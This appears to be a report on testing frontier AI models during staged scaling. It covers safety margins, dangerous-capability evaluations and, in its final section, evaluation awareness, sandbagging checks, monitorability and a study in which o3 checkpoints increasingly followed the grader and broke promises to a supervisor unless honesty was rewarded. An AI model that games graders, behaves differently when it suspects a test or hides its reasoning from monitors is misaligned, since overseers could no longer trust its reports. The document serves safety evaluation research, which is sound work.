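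Some of the gains came from using more compute for each answer. In one case, researchers had a model write 100 solutions to each mathematics problem and trained a second model to pick the best. A model with 6 billion parameters then beat one with 175 billion, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. Training the second model took only about 0.05 percent as much compute as pretraining, but answering a question took about 200 times as much as before. The extra compute might deter an ordinary user, but it probably wouldn't deter someone who needed only one dangerous answer.

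These estimates are rough because Davidson and colleagues relied on other people's experiments, and researchers tend to publish the comparisons that favour their own methods. A gain on one test also may not apply to others. For example, fine-tuning Minerva was equivalent to using at least 67 times the compute in mathematics but only about 5 times on easier science tests.

In August 2025 Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the same idea to models trained to reason at length before answering. It fitted a curve of test scores against pretraining compute for OpenAI's ordinary models and used it to estimate how much compute they would have needed to match the reasoning models' scores. The gain was equivalent to around ten times as much compute, with a plausible range from no gain to a hundredfold. Reasoning training had probably added less than 20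 percent to the training compute. Results for Anthropic's models suggested that about half of the gain came from the training and half from thinking for longer, which would mean two multiplying gains of about threefold each if the total is tenfold. Creative writing barely improved, so a developer that tested only writing would have missed the change.

A developer can measure its own gains more directly by applying its newest post-training and tools to the model it tested at the last step, then running the same evaluations again. Any improvement comes from the new post-training and tools, because the pretrained model hasn't changed. The result is still a lower bound on what later methods might achieve.

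### Deriving the safety margin

If a developer acts only when a test shows that a model is dangerous, it may act too late, because the model could have become dangerous at any point since the previous test. The developer needs a safety margin large enough to cover everything that can happen between tests.

Suppose a model would become dangerous at an effective compute of $K$, and the model that has just been tested is at $X$. Before the next test, pretraining may multiply effective compute by up to $s$, and post-training may add a further factor of up to $g$. The model could therefore reach $X \times s \times g$. To keep this at or below the danger level, the developer needs

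$$X \le \frac{K}{s \times g}.$$

With $s = 4$ and $g = 1.5$, once a model reaches a sixth of the danger level, the developer must either put stronger safeguards in place or stop. Here $s$ must leave out post-training, or the calculation will count the same gains twice.

Other sources of error multiply the margin in the same way. If training continues during four weeks of testing, and effective compute is growing tenfold a year, it grows by a factor of 1.2 during the tests. If the testers bring out only as much ability as a model with half the effective compute would show, the margin doubles. Together, these two errors raise the sixfold margin to about fourteenfold.

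Large post-training gains require a much larger margin. With fourfold steps and a tenfold gain from post-training, the margin would have to be fortyfold. A developer with a sixfold margin could exceed it through post-training alone. It is therefore sensible to test after every planned round of major post-training, so that the margin has to cover only the smaller improvements in between.

The margin also has to be turned into a test score, since nobody can measure $K$ in a model directly. Suppose experts think a model would be dangerous if it scored 60 percent on some test without multiple-choice answers, and that the score follows the curve in the earlier ladder example, where ten times the compute lowers $-\ln Q$ by a quarter. A model at a sixth of the danger level would then score about 53 percent.

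That is uncomfortably close to 60. With 100 questions, the standard error of the score is about 5 points, so chance alone could hide most of the margin. With 1,000 questions, it falls to about 1.6 points. A sixfold margin in compute can be a thin margin in the score testers measure.

Another way to build in a margin is to make the test easier for the model to pass. According to Davidson and colleagues, Anthropic did this in 2023 by counting a task as passed if the model succeeded 10 percent of the time, and the threshold as met if the model passed half of the tasks. This triggers action earlier, but it's hard to say how much earlier without a fitted curve.

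### Testing during a hundredfold scale-up

The table compares three step sizes for a developer that plans to increase a model's effective compute a hundredfold. The intermediate tests come before the final model, which needs its own full tests. The margin is calculated with $g = 1.5$, and the last column with a four-week pause in training at each intermediate test.

| Step | Intermediate tests | Margin | Length of step at tenfold growth a year | Length at hundredfold growth a year | Total pause |
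|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 6 (at 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 times) | 3 | 3.6 months | 1.8 months | 24 weeks |
| Fourfold | 3 (at 4, 16 and 64 times) | 6 | 7.2 months | 3.6 months | 12 weeks |
| Sixfold | 2 (at 6 and 36 times) | 9 | 9.3 months | 4.7 months | 8 weeks |

If effective compute grows by a factor of $r$ each year, a step that multiplies it by $s$ lasts $12 \times \ln s / \ln r$ months. Tenfold growth is a fairly cautious assumption. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. With a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, effective compute would grow about twelvefold a year. With Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold gain, it would grow 41-fold, and a fourfold step would last four and a half months.

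The developer can improve all three schedules by spacing the tests evenly. With fourfold steps, the last increase is only from 64 to 100 times, which wastes some of the benefit of the third test. Three evenly spaced tests would make every step about 3.2-fold and reduce the margin needed from 6 to 4.7. Two evenly spaced tests would make each step about 4.6-fold, with a margin of 7.

I think fourfold is a reasonable default, because it halves the number of pauses compared with twofold steps and needs a smaller margin than sixfold, though the derivation doesn't require exactly four. A developer with poor forecasts, or with a model already close to the danger level, should take smaller steps.

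### What happens when progress speeds up

A schedule based on past growth can quickly become out of date. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

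On the main public measure, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress was about 1.9 times as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

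METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to help from AI. A trigger based on raw compute would therefore not have detected the change. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that algorithms must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double the overall pace, because compute is still growing at its old rate.

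If index scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, a doubling in the speed at which scores rise means that effective compute grows a hundredfold a year instead of tenfold. A fourfold step then takes 3.6 months instead of 7.2, and a fixed six-month interval allows a tenfold increase instead of about a threefold one. Even if progress were only 1.4 times as fast, a fourfold step would take about five months. Developers should therefore recalculate their time limits whenever they get a new estimate of the pace.

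They should include internal models in that estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could conclude that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The results for internal models ruled this out. An outside auditor who sees only released models may therefore approve a testing interval that is much too long.

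### Testing more often as scale rises

*When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests* (Hillebrandt, 2023) proposed testing more often as a training run gets larger. Automatic checks would become exponentially more frequent after $10^{22}$ FLOP, and training would stop automatically if performance jumped or seemed likely to far exceed that of the best existing models. Hillebrandt also wanted developers to try new algorithms and data at a much smaller scale first, because their effects are less predictable than those of extra compute.

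Hillebrandt suggests, for example, pausing at $10^{19}$ FLOP to see whether the new model is already much better than the previous frontier model. A small-scale trial is a good idea, but a model that small would almost always be far worse, even if the new recipe were a major breakthrough. Comparing it with a model trained on the old recipe with the same compute would be more informative. The fixed number of $10^{22}$ FLOP has a similar problem, because the same compute produces more capable models as algorithms improve.

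There is a stronger case for testing more often as a model approaches danger. Under the margin formula, the largest safe step from a model at $X$ is $K/(X \times g)$, which shrinks as $X$ grows. Suppose the developer's best estimate of the danger level is 100 times the current model's level, but the developer thinks it could be three times lower. With $g = 1.5$, the model must stay below $100/(3 \times 1.5)$, or about 22 times its current level, until better safeguards are ready. If the developer also limits every step to fourfold, it would test at 4, 16 and 22 times the current level, making the final step only 1.4-fold.

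The main argument against very frequent testing is that thorough tests require fine-tuning, custom tools and expert time, and some take longer than the steps themselves. Anthropic's 2023 work on biological risks took six months. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks, although it examined the company's research as a whole rather than one model. At hundredfold growth a year, a twofold step lasts less than eight weeks. A developer that did an 11-week review at every such step would have to either pause for most of the time or start the next step before seeing the results.

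Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If a developer runs 20 evaluations at each test, and each evaluation has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, six tests will produce 1.2 false alarms on average, compared with 0.6 for three tests. Staff who get used to dismissing alarms may dismiss a real one.

A developer can get most of the benefit of small steps with less work by running quick automatic evaluations on many checkpoints and saving the thorough tests for larger steps. If a quick evaluation gives a surprising result, the developer should run the thorough tests sooner. A reassuring result is not a reason to delay them, because quick evaluations cover fewer abilities and involve less effort to elicit them. If the thorough tests can't keep up even on this schedule, the developer has to slow down the scaling, because a larger step would also require a larger safety margin.

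## Testing each step for dangerous abilities

After each step, developers mostly test for three kinds of dangerous ability: helping with biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and automating AI research. The third is a less direct danger. A model that can do AI research makes the next step happen sooner, and people may understand less about how its successors were developed.

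A score means little without a comparison. The table gives a reasonable set of tasks, comparisons and warnings. The warnings are meant to come before there is proof that a model is dangerous, because a developer that waits for proof will have used up its safety margin.

| Area | Typical task | Comparison | Result that should count as a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Correct a laboratory protocol; help a novice write a full plan | Specialists; novices with only the internet | The model nears specialists at practical troubleshooting, or novices do clearly better with it |
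| Cyberattack | Find and exploit software flaws; take over a simulated network | Security professionals; the previous model | The model completes a whole attack on a realistic network without help |
| Automation of AI research | Speed up training code; run experiments lasting hours or days | Engineers with the same task and time; engineers using the previous model | The model matches engineers on day-long tasks, or research gets measurably faster |

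### Biological and chemical weapons

To cause harm, a person usually has to string together many accurate pieces of information, as Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) points out. A model can do well on textbook questions and still be of little use to someone whose experiment has failed. Developers have therefore added more practical tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers knowledge of biological risks, but also laboratory protocols, troubleshooting and predictions about proteins and viruses. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests.)

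The most direct test is an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others without it. Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 (2025) includes one on acquiring biological weapons. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help, so it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

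Even a small study detects an effect that large, but it may miss a smaller one. Suppose each group has 10 people and scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The difference between the groups then has a margin of error of roughly 18 points either way. The developer would need about 63 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points. A finding of "no significant uplift" from a study of 20 people is therefore weak evidence of safety.

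Developers deal with this uncertainty partly by acting early. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below its real threshold, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). OpenAI went further in July 2025, according to its *ChatGPT agent System Card*. It treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that the product could help a novice do severe harm.

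A novice is unlikely to invent a novel weapon, so tests for that risk need to compare how far specialists get with the model and without it. A few newer tests approach this indirectly. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes OpenAI's Bio-Probe, in which the model predicts whether experiments will support particular hypotheses. Seven academics supplied 21 results that they had not yet shared publicly, so the model could not have memorised them. With so few results, scores are imprecise. If testers marked each prediction right or wrong, a score near 50 percent would have a standard error of 11 percentage points.

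### Cyberattack

Cyber tests range from short exercises to complete attacks. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model breaks into a prepared system and retrieves hidden text. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* lists Cybench, a collection of such exercises, and CyberGym, which uses known flaws in real software. It also lists challenges from the security company Irregular and tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks.

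The ranges matter most for judging danger, since a real attacker has to get through every stage and recover from mistakes. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulation of a full network takeover, according to the AI vendor WaveSpeedAI. The count of complete takeovers would have been zero for every earlier model, giving developers no warning, so they should also record the furthest stage each model reached and how much human help it needed to get past the stage where it got stuck.

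Simulated networks usually lack some of the defences of real ones, such as staff who notice an intruder. This is a good reason not to equate a pass with the ability to attack a well-defended company, but a much weaker reason to delay responding to a pass, because the next scaling step might add a lot of capability.

### Automation of AI research

Tests of research ability can measure what a model does alone or how much faster people work with it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of the second kind of test. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly gave each person one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

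This study tested one task with an easily measured goal, and the results might be very different for a task such as choosing what to research. But the design suits a staged process well. The developer can give the control group the model from the previous step, so nobody has to work without AI, and the result is an estimate of what the latest step added.

General scores are a poor substitute for such tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that ranked highest on its own capabilities index. A developer would have had trouble telling from the index alone whether either model could replace research staff.

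### The order of work at a checkpoint

It makes sense to start with the cheapest tests and use the results to direct the expensive ones:

1. Run automated screens on every checkpoint of interest. These are question sets and short exercises that a computer can mark. Compare the scores with the written forecast.
2. Run agent tasks, in which the model uses tools and works through many actions towards a goal. Read a sample of the transcripts, because a model may fail for a trivial reason or succeed by cheating.
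3. Give the model to expert red-teamers. They should know where the first two stages produced surprises, but should also have time to look elsewhere.
4. If the model might now be useful to novices, run an uplift study.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes about 1,000 agent-task runs per model, with six independent attempts at each task. These could take a day in theory, but they take at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, some tasks need repair, and people have to review the runs in which the model may have cheated.

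Expert red-teaming takes more preparation. In 2023, Anthropic recommended that specialists and language-model experts first agree on what information would be dangerous, then spend more than 100 hours with the model. The specialists also have to learn how to get around its refusals. A developer that starts recruiting when the checkpoint is ready will probably be late, so it should book the experts during training and let them practise on the previous model.

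A low score can justify skipping a later stage only if the ability tested is one that a dangerous user would need, the score is far below the comparison group's, and the testers tried hard to raise it. If a model cannot troubleshoot simple laboratory protocols even with good prompts and tools, an expensive uplift study is hard to justify. A high score on a question set proves much less, because making a weapon takes more than knowing facts. Some open-ended red-teaming should go ahead even when every screening test is reassuring.

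### Elicitation, and why an unfinished model scores too low

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Testers improve the prompts, provide suitable tools, allow enough computation, and sometimes fine-tune the model on examples of the task. They also choose a scaffold, the program that passes the model's actions to its tools and returns the results.

METR tries out scaffolds and fixes spurious failures on a small development set of tasks, then runs the model on a separate, larger set to produce the score. Without this separation, testers could tune the set-up to the tasks they report on. METR also checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens to finish.

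The number of attempts can matter as much as the prompt. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.05$, the chance of at least one success is 40 percent in ten attempts and 79 percent in thirty. Someone attacking software remotely can often try many times and see at once when something works, so the 79 percent figure may be the relevant one. For someone growing a pathogen, each failure is a serious setback and its cause may be unclear, so reliability on the first attempt is usually more informative for laboratory work.

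An unfinished checkpoint is especially likely to score too low. It has seen only part of its training data and may have had no post-training, so it may ignore instructions, use tools badly or stop reasoning too soon. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, warn that models without post-training generally do not show everything they could do.

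The developer can narrow the gap by giving the checkpoint a short version of the planned post-training. It can then estimate the remaining gap from the previous model, for which it has both an early checkpoint and the finished version. Suppose the previous model scored 30 percent at the checkpoint and 42 percent when finished. On the scale from the earlier ladder example, $-\ln Q$ fell from 1.20 to 0.87, or by 28 percent. If the new checkpoint scores 40 percent, the same proportional fall would take the finished model to about 52 percent. The developer should compare that estimate, rather than the measured 40 percent, with the warning level. If the new post-training is more ambitious than the old, the 52 percent estimate is too low.

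### Several snapshots from one training run

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in early 2026, at several points in training. The model's system card describes snapshots that had been through broad safety training, "helpful-only" snapshots from which Anthropic had removed the safeguards and the training against harmful answers, and the final release candidate.

Anthropic then checked whether the models had refused the dangerous-capability tests or deliberately underperformed on them. It had another model read 1,000 randomly sampled transcripts from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a helpful-only one. Anthropic thought a model was unlikely to hold back regularly without ever mentioning it in its visible reasoning. That is plausible for a model of that generation, but later models may be better at telling when they are being tested.

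Sample size limits what such a check can establish. If a perfect reader found no cases in 1,000 random transcripts, the true rate would probably be below 0.3 percent. If the transcripts were split evenly among four snapshots, the upper limit for any one snapshot would be about 1.2 percent. A model that held back only on the few most dangerous tasks could easily stay below that limit.

When a developer tests several versions of a model, the cautious choice is to use the best score in each area, because different snapshots can be strongest in different areas and the helpful-only version may show abilities that refusals hide in the others. But the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. With four equally able snapshots and a standard error of 5 points, the top score will be about 5 points above the true level on average. At a single step, an overestimate is the safer error. To compare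 steps, the developer has to test the same number of snapshots at each one, or the trend will partly reflect the number tested.

### What outside testers need

Outside testers can reduce the developer's conflict of interest and contribute expertise it lacks. OpenAI recruited 41 outside specialists for GPT-4, according to the Frontier Model Forum, and gave them both early versions and versions with safeguards still in development. Ahmad and colleagues write that such early access helps to show a model's basic risks, but that the findings may be obsolete once the developer has improved the model or its safeguards.

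For staged scaling, early access is worth that cost, because the decision concerns the next training step as well as release. Ordinary access to the finished product is not enough. Outside testers need:

- A version without safety training or filters. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same parameters, but Anthropic gave Fable 5 additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. A tester with access only to Fable 5 could badly underestimate what a thief would obtain.
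- The ability to fine-tune. This shows how cheaply an attacker could undo the safety training, and whether a little specialised data produces a large gain. The developer can run the training on its own computers, so the testers never need a copy of the parameters.
- A family of models at several sizes, or the models from earlier steps, with the same post-training. With one model, testers can measure a level. With several, they can check the developer's forecast and see whether an ability is speeding up. Anthropic's biology experts found in 2023 that larger models seemed more capable, which nobody could have learned from a single model.
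- The model's reasoning and facts about its training. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5, reading the reasoning helped it conclude that strategic underperformance was unlikely and exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).
- Enough time and computation to repeat the developer's most important tests, and the right to say what they could not publish.

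Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment of research at Anthropic, but METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know how much is missing. Under a weaker agreement, they might have assumed that the published evidence was complete.

Developers have fair reasons to hesitate before sharing a helpful-only model, which is dangerous if it leaks, or details of training, which are commercially valuable. Secure rooms, vetted staff and narrow redactions can address most of these concerns. If a developer still refuses, the testers should say which abilities they could not assess, because readers will otherwise take a short list of passed tests to mean that the model is safe.

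### METR's November 2026 update

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It recruits professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times their successful attempts. It then fits a curve for the chance that a model succeeds at a task of human length $t$, which one can write as

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

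Here $h$ is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. With $\beta = 1$, a model with a horizon of 12 hours would succeed at least 80 percent of the time only on tasks of up to 3 hours. The horizon describes difficulty, not how long a model can work unsupervised. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

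In the November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the best horizon was about one hour. It now doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with the 4.3 months that METR (2026) calculated in January for models since 2023. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

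At that pace, the horizon would quadruple in 7.2 months, which is how long a fourfold step takes if effective compute grows tenfold a year. A model with a 27-hour horizon would be followed by one with a horizon of about 108 hours, or nearly three working weeks.

The update also added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below" it.

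There are few such tasks, and people have to mark them, so it is hard to fit a trend. METR also had to estimate how long most of the longer checkable tasks would take a person. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports both limits and an outside comparison by the investor Ramez Naam. Using company data, Naam put the 80 percent horizon on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, or about 5 and 11 hours.

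The gap is so wide partly because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, while real work depends on context that the model may lack. A dangerous project such as a long cyberattack probably falls somewhere between the two, so neither number alone is a good measure of the danger.

Changes in time horizons are more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human task times would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A developer can therefore put more trust in a finding that a model's horizon is twice the previous model's than in a rule that requires action at exactly 40 hours.

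Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks hardly got more difficult for AI as the time humans needed rose from about 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

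### When a test becomes too easy

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that it can no longer show which model is better. METR's previous set of tasks had reached this point by early 2026. According to METR (2026), the set had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and the newest models failed relatively few of them. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

For example, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the interval covers about 13 months of progress, or nearly two fourfold steps. The estimate for the previous model, Opus 4.5, was about 5 hours, so even the apparent gain of more than twofold was hard to measure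 precisely.

Ordinary question sets fail in the same way. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and scores follow the curve from the earlier ladder example. A fourfold step then produces these gains:

| Score before the step | Score after | Gain in points | Gain divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25.8% | 5.8 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 55.8% | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| 80% | 82.9% | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 95% | 95.8% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

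The same increase in compute produces a clear gain when the model starts at 20 percent, but one too small to distinguish from noise when it starts at 95 percent. A few errors in the answer key would make the gain in the last row even harder to detect. Someone reading only the results might be reassured by the flat score and conclude that the ability had levelled off, when the model could have become far better at tasks harder than any in the test.

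A saturated test can still catch a fault, such as a sudden drop in a model's score, but it cannot support a claim that the model remains below a danger level. The developer should introduce a harder test while scores on the old one are still in the middle of the range, and run both on the same few models. Comparing the two sets of scores lets the developer continue the trend without mistaking a change of test for a change in ability.

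Replacement tests take a lot of work to build. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would need 3,200 hours of specialist work, even if everyone succeeded. If the next model can handle tasks of 108 hours, timing people on tasks of that length would need 10,800 hours, more than five years of full-time work for one person. Measuring that model well would also require some longer tasks, because tasks of 108 hours would only match its horizon. The developer therefore needs to start building the next model's test before training the model.

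## Testing each step for misbehaviour and for loss of monitorability

Ability tests measure what a model can do when asked, but they reveal little about what it does unprompted, such as working around a restriction or hiding a mistake. A developer therefore has to test behaviour separately at every step.

Behaviour is harder to test than ability because the model can react to the test. A larger or longer-trained model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. It may have learned to produce whatever its grader scores highly, or its written reasoning may reveal less about what it is doing.

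GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a good example. The table compares it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using figures from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Runs with falsified data in a simulated research task | 36 of 100 | 17 of 10,000 |
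| Simulated coding tasks in which the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| Success at following instructions about how to write its reasoning | 16.1% | 60.9% |

Astra behaved much better than Sol, but the improvement is harder to trust because Astra also suspected tests more often and had far more control over its written reasoning.

### Evaluation awareness in larger models

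Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Researchers can look for it in the model's written reasoning or train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the network's internal activity. A probe can find awareness that the model never mentions, but it shows only that the information is present, not that the model acts on it.

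*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used probes to measure evaluation awareness in 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. Awareness rose with size along a power law, the same kind of curve that describes how loss changes with size. If this were true of models in general, a developer could forecast its next model's awareness before training it.

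*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) tested the claim on 11 models from three families and found no uniform trend. In two of the families, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the best probe's accuracy either fluctuated or fell as model size increased. The signal moved to earlier layers in the larger models, so a probe fixed at one depth could give a misleading trend. The probes' results often didn't match the models' behaviour.

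The clues that models use to recognise a test may also change with scale. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, studied six small open models. The smaller ones reacted to the format of a prompt, while the larger ones often inferred from the situation that it was a test. Changing the layout of a test might therefore disguise it from a developer's early models but not from its later ones. All six models are far smaller than those at the frontier, so a developer should measure awareness in its own series of models instead of relying on results from others.

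Most of the public evidence on frontier models comes from their written reasoning. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tested a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage. Astra's reasoning included the idea that it might be in a test in 41.1 percent of samples at the "xhigh" setting for reasoning effort and 50.6 percent at the maximum, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5 at "xhigh". Apollo could not make this comparison with Astra's immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had no access to that model's reasoning.

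These rates are several times higher than the 9.6 percent in OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, so a figure for evaluation awareness means little unless the test and reasoning effort are reported with it.

### Reward-seeking during a training run

During reinforcement learning, a model can earn high scores from the automated grader either by doing what its developer intended or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, but they lead to different behaviour when the grader is wrong or absent, as it often will be in real use.

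Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The method works like this:

1. Write thousands of fictional documents in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. For example, the grader might favour double quotation marks in computer code while users favour single ones.
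2. Fine-tune one copy of the checkpoint on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same tasks, without mentioning anyone's preferences.
4. Compare how often each copy shows the behaviour. The more the behaviour follows the grader's supposed preference, the more the model is reward-seeking.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but it can reveal that the scenario is a test. When the researchers tried it, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and sided with the users. Documents that described only the grader also failed, because models assumed that other authorities shared its preference.

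If $R_1$ is the rate of some behaviour when the grader favours it, and $R_2$ the rate when the grader opposes it, the size of the effect is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

Using odds in this way makes results comparable even when one of the rates is already close to 0 or 100 percent.

The researchers first tried the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please a different authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. They then applied it to checkpoints of o3 on 14 coding evaluations. Later checkpoints sided with the grader more often, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. Their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so the checkpoints had not simply become more suggestible.

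The most worrying result concerns honesty. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the job. About 300 runs per condition gave these rates of broken promises:

| Checkpoint | Documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents described a grader that rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
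| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87 percent rate even before it saw any documents. It mostly became honest when it had learned that honesty would score well. It might therefore have scored very well on an ordinary honesty test with an obvious grader.

Someone reading only the models' reasoning would probably have missed the change. In a separate set of tests for reward-seeking, the two checkpoints reasoned openly about graders at nearly the same rate, in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes where the model had written nothing about it.

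This result comes from one run of one model, and safety training might have reduced the effect in the version of o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers also could not rule out that one set of documents was more persuasive than the other for some unrelated reason. But their proposed mechanism is plausible. Working out what the grader wants helps in almost every training environment, so more training gives a model more chances to learn it. Cheating seems to speed this up. In a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on coding tests, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

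A developer scaling in steps needs to test behaviour at several checkpoints during a long round of reinforcement learning. A test at the end measures the level of reward-seeking, but the developer has to compare it with earlier checkpoints to tell whether that level is still rising.

### How monitorability changes over a model's life

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Much of that evidence now comes from the chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes before it acts or answers. Developers use a second model to monitor this text.

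*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, introduced three kinds of tests of monitorability. In the first, testers add a hint to the prompt and ask the monitor whether it influenced the model's answer. In the second, they give the model a problem with few possible solutions and ask the monitor which steps the model took. In the third, they ask the monitor whether the model's work has some property they can check independently, such as cheating. The score multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80 percent of real cases and wrongly flags 10 percent of innocent ones scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

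Longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor. OpenAI has since released most of the test data, so other developers can run the same tests at each of their scaling steps. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the data.

Training can raise or lower monitorability. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that scaling up reinforcement learning could lower it, because rewarding only the final outcome does nothing to keep the model's reasoning readable. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that the early stages of such training sometimes improve monitorability, but that this depends strongly on the training data and its diversity.

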